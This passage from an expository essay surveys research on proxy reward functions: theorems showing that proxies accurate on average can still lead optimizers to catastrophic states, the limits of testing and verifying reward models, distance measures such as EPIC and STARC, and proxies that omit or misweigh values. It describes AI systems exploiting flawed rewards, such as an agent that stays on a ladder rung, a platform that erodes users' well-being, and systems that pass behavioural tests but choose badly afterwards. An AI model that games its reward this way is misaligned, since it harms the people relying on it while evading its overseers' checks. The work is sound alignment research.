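Clamping prevents ties. People give the fully open valve a 1, so adding a spike at the closed valve to the original function would only produce a tie. Clamping slightly lowers the proxy's score for every excellent state, which leaves the closed valve as the only state with the highest score. These reductions are within the tolerance, so they don't count as errors, as they did in the finite theorem.

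In a narrow band of positions next to the closed valve, human value is close to 0. Outside the band, the proxy's rating stays below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability that any given optimizer chooses a position there goes to 0. Since the band can be as narrow as one likes, expected human value also goes to 0, which makes the proxy catastrophic.

Other measures of average agreement would not reveal the problem with this proxy. Its mean error is about 0.005 and its correlation with human value is 0.99. Shrinking α and β together brings the mean error arbitrarily close to 0, and it also brings the correlation arbitrarily close to 1 if human value varies across the test states.

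The finite and continuous theorems are consistent with each other. If ten numbers with three decimal places each describe a world, it has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the finite threshold is about 10⁻³⁰. Each additional decimal place divides the threshold by ten billion. As the number of decimal places grows without limit, the description becomes continuous and the threshold goes to zero.

Cross and colleagues admit that their construction is "not particularly natural". It proves that a catastrophic proxy exists but does not show how likely training is to produce one. It also depends on premises that a developer might hope to change.

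### Power and sampling

The first of these premises is unlimited optimization. In the valve world, the spike is rated only 0.05 higher than the best accurately rated positions, and only the last 0.016% of the valve's travel is rated above 0.95. If the Boltzmann optimizer starts from a uniform distribution, the spike becomes more likely than all other positions combined at about k = 159. Below that level the proxy mostly works, as in the example with one bad state in a million.

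A stricter test only postpones the turning point. Making β a thousand times smaller moves it only from 159 to about 309. Halving the tolerance α has a similar effect, because it halves the spike's lead. A developer who knew the most power a system would have, and how it searched, could in principle choose safe values of α and β. Without that knowledge, no values are safe, because some optimizers go straight to the top-rated state at any k above zero.

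The proof also requires the sampling distribution to have a probability density, so that no single state has a positive chance of appearing in the test and shrinking a region enough makes its probability as small as needed. Otherwise, shrinking the spike might not bring its probability under the limit. The density can have any shape. If it is zero in some region, the proxy can be wrong throughout that region, not just in a thin spike.

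Cross and colleagues give an exception. Suppose there is exactly one worst state and the test checks only that state. Any proxy that passes must rate it within α of its true value of 0, so the proxy cannot rate that state highest and cannot be fully catastrophic. This holds for every β. But the test gives very little protection, because the proxy can still peak right next to the tested state. An inspector who checks only the closed valve would approve a proxy that peaks when the valve is 1% open, a position worth 0.01 to the town. For every η above zero, some η-catastrophic proxy still passes.

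Actual test sets resemble this exception more than they resemble a density. A benchmark with a thousand fixed cases gives each case a weight of one in a thousand. If the limit β is also one in a thousand, the proxy has to be right, within the tolerance, in every case, but there could still be a spike between any two cases. Adding known disasters to the benchmark helps with those exact disasters. Whether it helps with slightly different ones depends on how quickly the proxy's ratings can change from one state to the next.

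### How sharply a proxy can vary

Theorem 5.1 doesn't limit how steep the proxy can be. The spike in the valve world falls from 1 to 0.05 within 0.003 of the valve's range, a slope of over 300, and a stricter β requires a steeper one. If the proxy's slope were limited to 10, a spike of the same height would make the proxy wrong by more than 0.1 across 8% of the positions, and the test would easily detect it.

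Existing reward models' scores can change sharply after small changes to a text. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the test cases of RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, in ways that preserved their meaning or their correct ranking. In one example, changing a few words without changing the meaning reversed a model's preference. Changing only the format of answers to mathematical problems could reduce ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. On many altered cases, models that scored well on the original benchmark did worse than random guessing. The proposed remedy encourages smoothness by adding a training term that rewards the model for giving a text and its paraphrase similar scores. It cannot guarantee smoothness beyond the pairs in the training data.

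It is hard to guarantee a limit on how steeply a current network's output can change. Such a limit is called a *Lipschitz bound*. With a bound of L, moving the input a distance r can change the output by at most L times r. Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots and reward models, use self-attention, which in its standard form has no such bound over all inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes modified transformers that kept to a bound throughout training. With a bound of 10, a language model with 145 million parameters reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

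This number is an upper limit on the slope, obtained by combining limits for the separate parts of the network, and the true slope may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues found signs that it is. On one large batch of text, the largest internal activation was 160 in the model with the enormous bound, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But computing a network's exact slope is known to be hard, so a developer may be unable to prove that a proxy is smooth even when it is.

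### What a smoothness limit buys

A short derivation shows how much it would help if developers solved this problem and could guarantee a slope limit, a case that Cross and colleagues do not analyse.

Let f and g each change by at most L per unit of distance, where the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The gap between f and g can then change by at most 2L per unit, since one function may rise while the other falls. Suppose the proxy is off by h in some state x. At a distance r from x, the error is still at least h − 2Lr, so it exceeds h/2 at every distance below h/(4L).

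With this way of measuring distance, the states within h/4L of x form a cube with sides of length h/2L. If x lies in a corner of the world, only part of the cube lies inside, but that part still has sides of h/4L. In n dimensions, an error of size h therefore forces errors above h/2 on a region with a volume of at least

(h/4L)ⁿ.

A spike can no longer be arbitrarily thin. If the test samples states uniformly, with a tolerance α of h/2 and a limit β of at most (h/4L)ⁿ, then any proxy that passes, and so agrees with human value on average, is within h of it in every state.

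A fully catastrophic proxy rates a worthless state 1, so h is 1. The smallest possible L is also 1, because human value must rise from 0 to 1 within a world one unit wide. The table gives the largest β that would exclude catastrophic proxies under this argument, for the smoothest possible functions and for functions ten times as steep.

| Dimensions (n) | L = 1 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
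| 3 | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ |

For the valve, a very loose test would be enough. With ten dimensions and L = 1, the limit is about one in a million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take around three million random checks without a failure, which is difficult but conceivable. With a hundred dimensions it is infeasible, and a hundred is still very few, enough to give the positions of only 33 atoms. Ruling out partial catastrophes requires an even stricter test. If the test must exclude proxies that lead to states worth 0.5 or less, h is only 0.5, and the limit in ten dimensions falls from one in a million to about one in a billion.

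The derivation assumes that human values, too, are smooth, and developers cannot make them so. Ten metres of track may separate a near miss from a collision. If one kilometre counts as one unit, human value drops from 0.9 to 0 within a hundredth of a unit, a slope of 90. For a world consisting only of the positions of two trains, β would then have to be about eight in a million. A proxy with a much lower slope limit would not solve this, because it could not represent the collision properly.

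### Why cleverer testing does not avoid the problem

A theorem on optimization suggests that choosing test cases well, instead of sampling them at random, would not greatly reduce the number of checks needed. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) considers the same kind of world, with the same measure of distance and a slope limit L. If the only way to learn about a function is to check its value in one state at a time, finding a state where it is within ε of its lowest value takes at least (L/2ε)ⁿ checks in the worst case.

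In the proof, an opponent makes up the function as the questions come in. The opponent divides the world into pⁿ equal boxes and answers every question with 0. After fewer than pⁿ questions, at least one box contains no question, so the opponent can declare that the function dips to −L/2p in the middle of that box. The dip is consistent with all the answers and with the slope limit, so the questioner could not have known about it. Nesterov adds that no method does better in the worst case than checking the points of a regular grid.

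Testers face this problem when they look for the state that a proxy overrates most, which is where f − g is lowest. If f − g changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, finding a value within 0.1 of the lowest takes at least 5ⁿ checks in n dimensions. That is about 10 million checks in ten dimensions and 8 × 10⁶⁹ in a hundred.

The same theorem applies to an AI system that can only try out options and see their ratings. A spike that is hard for testers to find is also hard for such a system to find, which is a serious argument against assuming unlimited optimization. But the system's search is easier, because each of the testers' checks requires a human to judge a state's real value, while the system only needs to evaluate its own function, which a computer can do quickly. The system may also be able to go beyond trial and error, using the gradients of g or other knowledge of how g works to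 look for high ratings. Testers have no comparable way to look inside f.

Average agreement is far easier to check. Krieg and Ullrich (2026) give the standard result in *Approximation of Functions*, a survey of what people can learn about a function from a limited number of samples. If we estimate the average of a quantity that never exceeds 1 by taking its mean over randomly drawn states, the typical error is at most one divided by the square root of the number of samples, in any number of dimensions. Ten thousand checks are therefore enough to estimate a proxy's mean error to within about 0.01, even if the world has a million coordinates.

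Learning a function's value everywhere can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even if the function is much smoother than a slope limit requires. The survey considers infinitely smooth functions whose derivatives of every order are no larger than 1. Recovering any such function to within a fixed error below 1, in every state, takes at least 2^(n/2) samples in n dimensions (rounding n/2 down), or about 10¹⁵ for a hundred dimensions. With fewer samples, there is always a "fooling function" that is zero at every sampled state and reaches 1 somewhere else. Its negative is also zero at those states, so the samples cannot distinguish the two. Choosing the samples at random does not remove the exponential growth.

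Krieg and Ullrich add that smoothness can still help, since a slightly different definition of infinitely smooth functions escapes this growth, but they think assumptions about a function's structure are often more useful when there are many dimensions. *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if we know only that a function belongs to a smoothness class with exponential growth, no approximation method can avoid that growth, including neural networks. Avoiding it requires a further assumption, for example that the function is built up from simpler functions or that the relevant states lie on a surface with few dimensions. The surface assumption fits much real data, but it would have to hold for the states an optimizer can reach, which may lie far from that data.

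Suppose value on the 30-switch railway is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two switches. Such a function has only 466 adjustable numbers: one constant, 30 for the single switches and 435 for the pairs. If the proxy has the same form and agrees exactly with human values in the 466 settings where at most two switches are turned, it agrees in all 1,073,741,824 settings. This structure rules out a catastrophic proxy, because a rating that singles out one setting of the 30 switches does not have this form.

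Everything then depends on whether the assumption holds for both functions. Krieg and Ullrich note that in practice the application determines what the function is like, so nobody can choose it. If a crash on this railway required three particular switches to be turned at once, the proxy could pass all 466 checks and still miss it.

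## What agreement in every state would guarantee, and whether it can be checked

If developers could guarantee that their proxy is never off by more than α in any state, they could let an AI system optimize it without limit and lose at most 2α of human value. To prove this, let x* be the state people value most and x̂ the state with the highest proxy score.

1. f(x̂) ≥ g(x̂) − α, because the proxy overrates x̂ by at most α.
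2. g(x̂) ≥ g(x*), because no state has a higher rating than x̂.
3. g(x*) ≥ f(x*) − α, because the proxy underrates x* by at most α.

Together, these lines give f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − 2α. The bound can't be improved. With an α of 0.05, the proxy might rate a state worth 0.90 and a state worth 0.80 at 0.85 each, and an optimizer that picks the worse one loses the full 0.10. If a weaker optimizer reaches states whose average proxy rating is within δ of the highest, its average loss is at most 2α + δ.

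The proof uses the proxy's error in only two states, one of which the optimizer picks because the proxy rates it highly. Agreement on average doesn't limit the error in either state. If the proxy badly overrates x̂, line 1 fails, and people can lose everything they value.

### Small compared with what

Whether an error of α is small depends on the difference between the best and worst results the system can achieve. On a scale from 0 to 1, an α of 0.05 gives a guarantee that allows a loss of 0.10. If every outcome the system can bring about has a value between 0.50 and 0.58, that guarantee is worthless, because even the worst outcome satisfies it.

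This is easy to overlook when a system collects rewards over time, because its largest single reward may be far above anything it can earn on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an earlier paper than the one that introduced the contemporary value, constructed an example with three states:

- In the *common state*, the agent earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability q at each step.
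- Success takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 per step. This state is worth visiting only because it leads somewhere better. The agent can stay there or move on.
- Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, where it earns a large reward, M, for one step before returning to the common state.

The best policy is to always move, which earns q(M − 1)/(1 + 2q) per step on average. The worst is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, losing 1 at every step.

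Now suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20. With M = 100 and q = 1/100, values chosen here for illustration, the long-run averages per step are as follows.

| | Stay in the common state | Always move | Stay at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1.03 | 5 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal for good, which is the worst possible behavior. The proxy's only error is 6, or 6% of the largest reward, but the best and worst true averages are less than 2 apart. The 2α bound still holds, since the actual loss of 1.97 is below the bound of 12. For the bound to rule out this outcome, α would have to be below about 1% of M. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the attainable range, α would have to be below about 0.1% of M.

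The trap also depends on how hard the terminal goal is to reach. With this proxy, the agent gets stuck only if q is below 1/19. If the common state were easier to leave, repeated trips to the terminal goal would earn more proxy reward than staying put.

Learning from people's choices can easily produce an error of this kind. In an example from the paper, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant can't tell whether she likes vegetables or only wants to be healthy. Common methods of reward learning assume that she chose the thing she finds rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take account of where each step leads, a standard method with unlimited data learns the future reward each state leads to instead of the reward the state itself gives. Optimizing this learned reward in the three-state example leads to the trap. Even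 a slight mixture of the two can be enough, since their proof works for any q below 1/30 and any M above 900 if future reward makes up at least a tenth of the proxy.

The theorem about what the standard method learns applies to any environment with finitely many states, but the proofs that what it learns is a trap cover only the three-state example. The paper predicts similar trouble wherever a system can rarely repeat the thing people want but can endlessly repeat a step towards it. It cites a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

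### Distances that bound the loss

Researchers have also looked for a single number that measures how far apart two reward functions are and limits the damage from optimizing the wrong one. EPIC, the distance based on correlation, comes with such a limit. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that a system which behaves optimally for the proxy loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

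of the true reward. D is the EPIC distance, from 0 to 1, and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward function R. The discount factor γ says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. K is a density ratio. It must be large enough that neither the policy that is best for the true reward nor the one that is best for the proxy makes any transition more than K times as likely as it is in the data used to measure D.

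Including K makes a measure of average agreement usable here, but K can be very large. If the data covers all transitions equally, K can be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In a small maze with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000. With a γ of 0.95, the loss is then at most 12.8 million times D times the size of the reward, so the guarantee is very weak even when D is 0.001. Data from the situations that the two policies visit would give a smaller K, but developers would first have to find those policies, which is often intractable, according to the paper.

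Skalse and colleagues raise another objection, which also applies to the three-state example. EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies achieve almost the same total. A loss of 1 is serious if the best and worst totals differ by only 1. They prove that EPIC gives no bound on the loss relative to this difference. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.

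Their alternative, STARC, first removes differences between reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, then scales both functions to the same size and measures the distance between them. Write J(π) for the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. They call a distance d *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

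J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d.

A distance is *complete* if a similar inequality holds in the other direction, so that a large distance always means a large loss for some pair of policies. Every STARC distance is sound and complete. Any distance with these two properties can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect anyone to improve substantially on the STARC distances.

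STARC can guarantee a minimum loss because it is calculated for one particular environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* states that no distance can guarantee one in arbitrary environments. If the agent's actions have no effect, for example, every policy earns the same and no proxy can do any harm. STARC's guarantee doesn't carry over to an environment that works differently, whereas EPIC's bound does as long as K still covers the new optimal policies.

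Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states. EPIC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.78, compared with 0.86 for a STARC distance built with the same norms and 0.87 for a better variant. Estimates were much rougher in a continuous environment, a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between a reward function and an equivalent version of it was 0.90 instead of the correct 0, although the estimates still put the four comparison functions in the expected order.

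Later work also uses STARC to compare reward functions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version in which 0 means that two reward functions rank policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses STARC to study how wrong assumptions about behaviour affect methods that infer rewards from it.

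The weak point of the STARC bound is the constant U, which can be very large in a large world. In the earlier invented world of a million states, the proxy is right everywhere except for one worthless state that it rates highest. Skalse and colleagues explain that one-off choices like this can be treated much as STARC treats policies, by shifting each value function by a constant and then scaling it to a fixed length. If we subtract the averages, scale both functions to length 1 and halve the straight-line distance between them, we get about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet unlimited optimization of this proxy loses the entire range of human value. U must therefore be at least 520 in this world, and in similar worlds it grows with the square root of the number of states.

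We could instead scale and compare the functions by the largest value in any single state. The distance then rises to 1, the maximum. In a large world, a distance must be sensitive to a single bad state to give a useful guarantee, and developers must know that state's true value to measure such a distance.

### What clean samples can establish

Outside benchmarks, nobody has written down the true reward function. Developers can only ask people about one state at a time, so they usually test a sample. Suppose the proxy is off by more than α in a share p of all states. The probability that n random draws miss all of these bad states is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who checks n random states and finds no bad ones can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of all states are bad.

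For the railway with 30 switches and 1.07 billion settings, this gives the following limits.

| Random checks, all clean | Largest plausible share of bad settings | Bad settings this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,200 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |
| 3.2 billion | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 |

The last row matches the earlier figure of 3.2 billion random checks to find a single bad setting. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% requires comparatively few extra checks, since it only changes the 3 in the formula to about 7, but halving the permitted share of bad states always doubles the number of checks.

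Even these figures hold only if the tester draws the states independently and the proxy was not trained on them. If the tester finds a bad state and the developers retrain the proxy to fix it, the result is a new proxy, and the tester must restart the count from zero.

The case against certifying agreement in every state is that the largest error depends on every state. A change in one tiny region can raise that error from zero to the full length of the scale while leaving almost every possible test result the same. Cross and colleagues use such a change, a thin spike, in their proof.

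Since the 2α proof uses only two states, a developer might try checking only the state the system chooses. The system would optimize the proxy in a simulation, and people would judge the state it chose before anything happened in reality. Researchers commonly evaluate learned rewards in roughly this way, by training a system on them and watching what it does. If the simulation is accurate and people judge the result correctly, a single check shows whether this choice is good.

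Testing a system's behavior doesn't show what it will choose under other conditions. In an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The system goes to A and passes the test. If A is no longer available after deployment, it goes to C, the worst of the three. A more powerful system can cause the same problem even if the world hasn't changed, by finding a highly rated state that the tested system missed. Skalse and colleagues add that this kind of test takes a lot of resources, and that when it fails, it is hard to tell whether the reward or the training was at fault.

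### When a few tests settle every state

The sampling argument treats every state as a separate question, but the answers are sometimes connected. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design a kind of driving test for AI systems, in which a few questions show whether a system's behaviour is optimal by human standards.

They assume that the human's reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state, that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, and that the robot always acts to maximize its own reward. The test then works as follows:

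1. Ask the robot for its reward in up to k states whose features are linearly independent, meaning that no state's features are a weighted combination of the others'.
2. Solve the resulting equations to recover the robot's weights.
3. Check that under these weights, every action that is best for the human scores higher than every action that isn't. Testers can work out the necessary comparisons in advance and leave out any that follow from the others.

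If the robot passes, anything it might choose to do in that environment is also optimal for the human. The number of questions depends on k, not the number of states, so 466 questions were enough for the railway whose value depends only on single switches and pairs of switches.

A tester can verify the robot without being told its rewards, by asking which of two routes it prefers. In one test world, a grid with an island, the reward is 50 for reaching the green goal, −1 for each white cell and −50 for each blue water cell. Two such questions are enough there to verify any robot that meets the assumptions. One checks whether the robot would rather finish than wander over more white cells, and the other checks whether it would rather cross white cells than water.

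The results are weaker when people can't state their reward function and can only say which of two options they prefer. Brown and colleagues tested this case in a driving simulation. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every candidate reward function correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate. That accuracy is encouraging for a first attempt but far too low to certify a system that could do serious damage.

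If the tester can only observe what the robot does in chosen states, exact verification is impossible, because the robot might act differently the next time it is in the same state. The paper offers shortcuts, but all of them can pass a misaligned robot. It also proves that two questions can establish approximate alignment across infinitely many environments, even for rewards that aren't weighted sums of known features. But the tester must know the human reward function and be able to build any environment, and the answer to each question has to include the robot's entire policy. On the large railway, one answer could contain more than a billion entries.

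Brown and colleagues identify the shared features as their biggest assumption. They note that the features can be very complicated, and could even come from a neural network whose last layer computes the weighted sum. This makes the method more widely applicable, but the test then depends on which outcomes the features distinguish. If the network gives a rare crash the same features as a safe arrival, every weighted sum assigns the two the same value. Human values, which rank them differently, then don't fit the assumed form, and the robot could answer all k questions correctly and still steer towards the crash.

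### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid testing the model state by state. A neural network's weights determine its output for every input, so they contain the information that a finite sample leaves out. In a personal account of the work, one ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate from the weights how often a model would fail catastrophically, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This could work even for failures too rare to have appeared in any sample.

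ARC calls such an estimate *mechanistic* but has no precise definition of the term. The main rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. One example uses the numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose a check of 1,000 random numbers finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, a surplus of 40. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two kinds balance, and corrects it only for the numbers checked. This gives 40/2³⁰, or almost exactly zero.

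This estimate relies on a presumption, and the researcher admits that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" if the presumption is false. ARC hopes that whenever a presumption fails, some underlying structure explains the failure, and that the estimator can use this structure once someone has found it.

ARC's leading result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. For inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, its algorithm estimates a network's average output from the weights with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. That accuracy is averaged over networks with random weights, so the result doesn't cover the worst case or trained networks, whose weights are far from random. The researchers are still looking for a way to describe what training adds, and they acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial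 example. They plan to monitor the training process itself, because most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, have received little attention.

If the method succeeded, it would measure the probability of failure over some distribution of inputs, which is still a form of average agreement. But it might estimate probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. On the 30-switch railway, a reliable estimate below one in 1.07 billion would rule out even one bad setting.

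But the weights show only what the network does. To decide whether a rating is an error, the estimator also needs the human value of the same state. ARC's plan therefore requires a mathematically defined function that scores outcomes, which the researcher considers the most neglected part of the work.

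## Proxies that value everything humans value but trade it off differently

Developers who can't write down human values in full might still be able to list what people care about and require an AI system to care about everything on the list. This would rule out Yudkowsky's example of a mind that has every human value except a dislike of repetition. It would also constrain the proxy in every state, not just on average.

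To study this idea, researchers describe each state x by a list of *attributes*, L₁(x) to Lₙ(x). Each attribute is a number that measures how much the state contains of one thing people value. Cross and colleagues mention happiness and the number of cats as examples. The human value function combines the attributes into a single number:

f(x) = U(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x))

U is continuous and *strictly increasing*, which means that more of any attribute makes a state better if the others stay the same. This is a strong assumption, since even cat lovers presumably don't want the number of cats to grow forever. People can't have unlimited amounts of everything, because the attributes compete for money, time and other resources. A combination of attributes is *feasible* if some state of the world has it.

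### Leaving an attribute out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used this model to study proxies that depend on only some of the attributes and rise with each of those. They assume that every attribute has a lowest possible value and that a combination s is feasible only if its cost C(s), which rises with every attribute, stays within a fixed limit.

If the robot that optimizes this proxy settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise its rating, so it had not yet reached the state with the highest rating. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, wrote that the assumptions of strict increase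 are "doing a lot of work". Without them, lowering an omitted attribute might free no resources, and the robot would then have no reason to lower it.

The paper's example is a platform that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of its content and the well-being of its community. Human value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

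Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below zero. If the platform always treats the two attributes in each pair alike, it goes through the following stages.

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
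| Even balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps until all four attributes are equal, which is the best feasible state. Further optimization does harm, and people end up worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

### How bad an omission is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving some attributes to their minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, but their second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of human value, the combinations of attributes that are worth at least that much and are within the cost limit, ignoring the minimum values, must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction puts it over the cost limit or below that level of value. Under this condition, optimizing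 an incomplete proxy can push human value below any given level, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth objects that this proviso may not hold. In his example, people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and neither attribute can be negative. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with no beauty and a happiness of 4.25. If both attributes started at 3, human value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both started at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, and people gain in the second because beauty can't fall below zero.

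Neth also points out that compactness excludes every value function with a lower bound, including any on a scale from 0 to 1. If we rescale an unbounded value function to fit between 0 and 1 without changing its ranking of states, the theorem no longer applies, even though the system still ends up in the same state and people still rank that state just as low among the alternatives.

He instead proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Since optimization drives the attribute to its minimum, people must end up worse off than they are now. This conclusion is less dramatic than unlimited loss, but it depends only on how people rank states and seems much closer to what they would worry about in practice.

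Actual Balance isn't necessary for harm, though. On the platform, a state with no diversity could be worth up to 17.3, more than the starting value of 16, and so could a state with no well-being. Actual Balance therefore fails, but the proxy still does harm because it eliminates both diversity and well-being.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. At each update, people choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the human value gained per unit of resources spent:

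sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

On the platform, each attribute's sensitivity equals 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy includes the right attributes. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. People should switch the system off or change its goal at that point, because any further optimization of the same proxy moves resources to where they do less good.

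Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving matters until the most sensitive attributes tie, if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates. They also assume that the robot is efficient, which *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, explains as never lowering an omitted attribute without a purpose. An inefficient robot might wreck the community's well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately.

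A stronger version is guaranteed to approach the best feasible state, given diminishing returns and rising costs. Each new proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others constant. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted that anyone would want this. If a tree is growing nearby and its height isn't in the proxy, the robot has to keep cutting it to keep its height constant.

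The same reviewer's more basic objection was that calculating the sensitivities requires the true human value function, and anyone who had that function could use it as the proxy. Neth agrees and suggests a more modest rule, under which people optimize a proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. They then need to know only whether life is improving. He admits that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have some other cause.

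### Getting the exchange rates wrong

Neth notes that a proxy can also simplify human values by including every attribute but combining them with a simpler formula. If true value is αx + βy and nobody knows the weights α and β, a developer might use x + y. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this mistake *misweighting* and gives the example of a reward that combines commute time with acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. People may agree that both matter but disagree about how many minutes of commute time a given cut in emissions is worth.

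Cross and colleagues took up this case. Their *tradeoff proxy* has the form

g(x) = V(L₁(x), …, Lₙ(x))

where V can be any continuous, strictly increasing function. The proxy uses exactly the same attributes as human value and always prefers more of each, but it may exchange them at different rates.

This condition rules out some of the worst proxies considered so far. At the railway junction, the two attributes can be the progress of train 1 and of train 2. A train makes good progress if it goes straight, less if it turns and none if it crashes. Sending both trains straight is best for each train and the crash is worst for each, so every tradeoff proxy ranks sending both straight highest and the crash lowest. The proxy that was wrong only about the crash doesn't meet this condition, although it met the one that allowed a single error.

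The condition does not determine how the proxy ranks two states when each is ahead on at least one attribute. If the attributes are independent and we draw two states at random, this happens half the time with two attributes and in 511 cases out of 512 with ten.

### The Pareto frontier

Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. The agent won't waste money, because that money could provide more meals or improve satisfaction. But if it values one extra meal more than any available improvement in satisfaction, it will serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The owners would probably have expected some compromise between the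 two things the agent was trained to care about.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can be raised without lowering another. For the restaurant, it runs from a few excellent meals to many bad ones. Cross and colleagues also include combinations that the world can approach but never reach.

An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy is one that leaves people with η or less under every optimizer in the limit. When the feasible set is bounded, such a proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier is worth η or less to humans (Theorem 6.1).

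One direction is easy to prove. A tradeoff proxy must rate a point on the frontier highest, because any other point can be improved in one respect without losing anything in another, and the proxy would rate the improved point higher. As in a finite world, the top-rated point of an η-catastrophic proxy can be worth no more than η to people.

For the other direction, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point s* and construct a tradeoff proxy that rates it above everything else. With two attributes, the construction can be drawn on paper:

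1. *Mark the forbidden corner.* Shade every point that is at least as high as s* in both attributes. The shaded area looks like a quarter of the plane with its corner at s*. Nothing in it is feasible except s* itself, because s* is on the frontier.
2. *Draw a curve around the corner.* The curve passes through s* and closely follows the two edges of the shaded area, leaning slightly outwards so that it always slopes downwards from left to right. Since there is a gap between the edges and the other feasible points, the curve can stay inside the gap and touch the feasible set only at s*.
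3. *Slide the curve along the diagonal.* Give all points on the original curve a rating of 0. A point that lies on the curve after it has moved by k in both attributes gets a rating of k, which is negative if the curve moved down and to the left.

The resulting proxy is continuous and rises with both attributes. All feasible points except s* lie below the original curve and have negative ratings, so every optimizer eventually concentrates its probability around s*. If s* is worth η or less to people, the proxy is η-catastrophic.

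### A quarter disc

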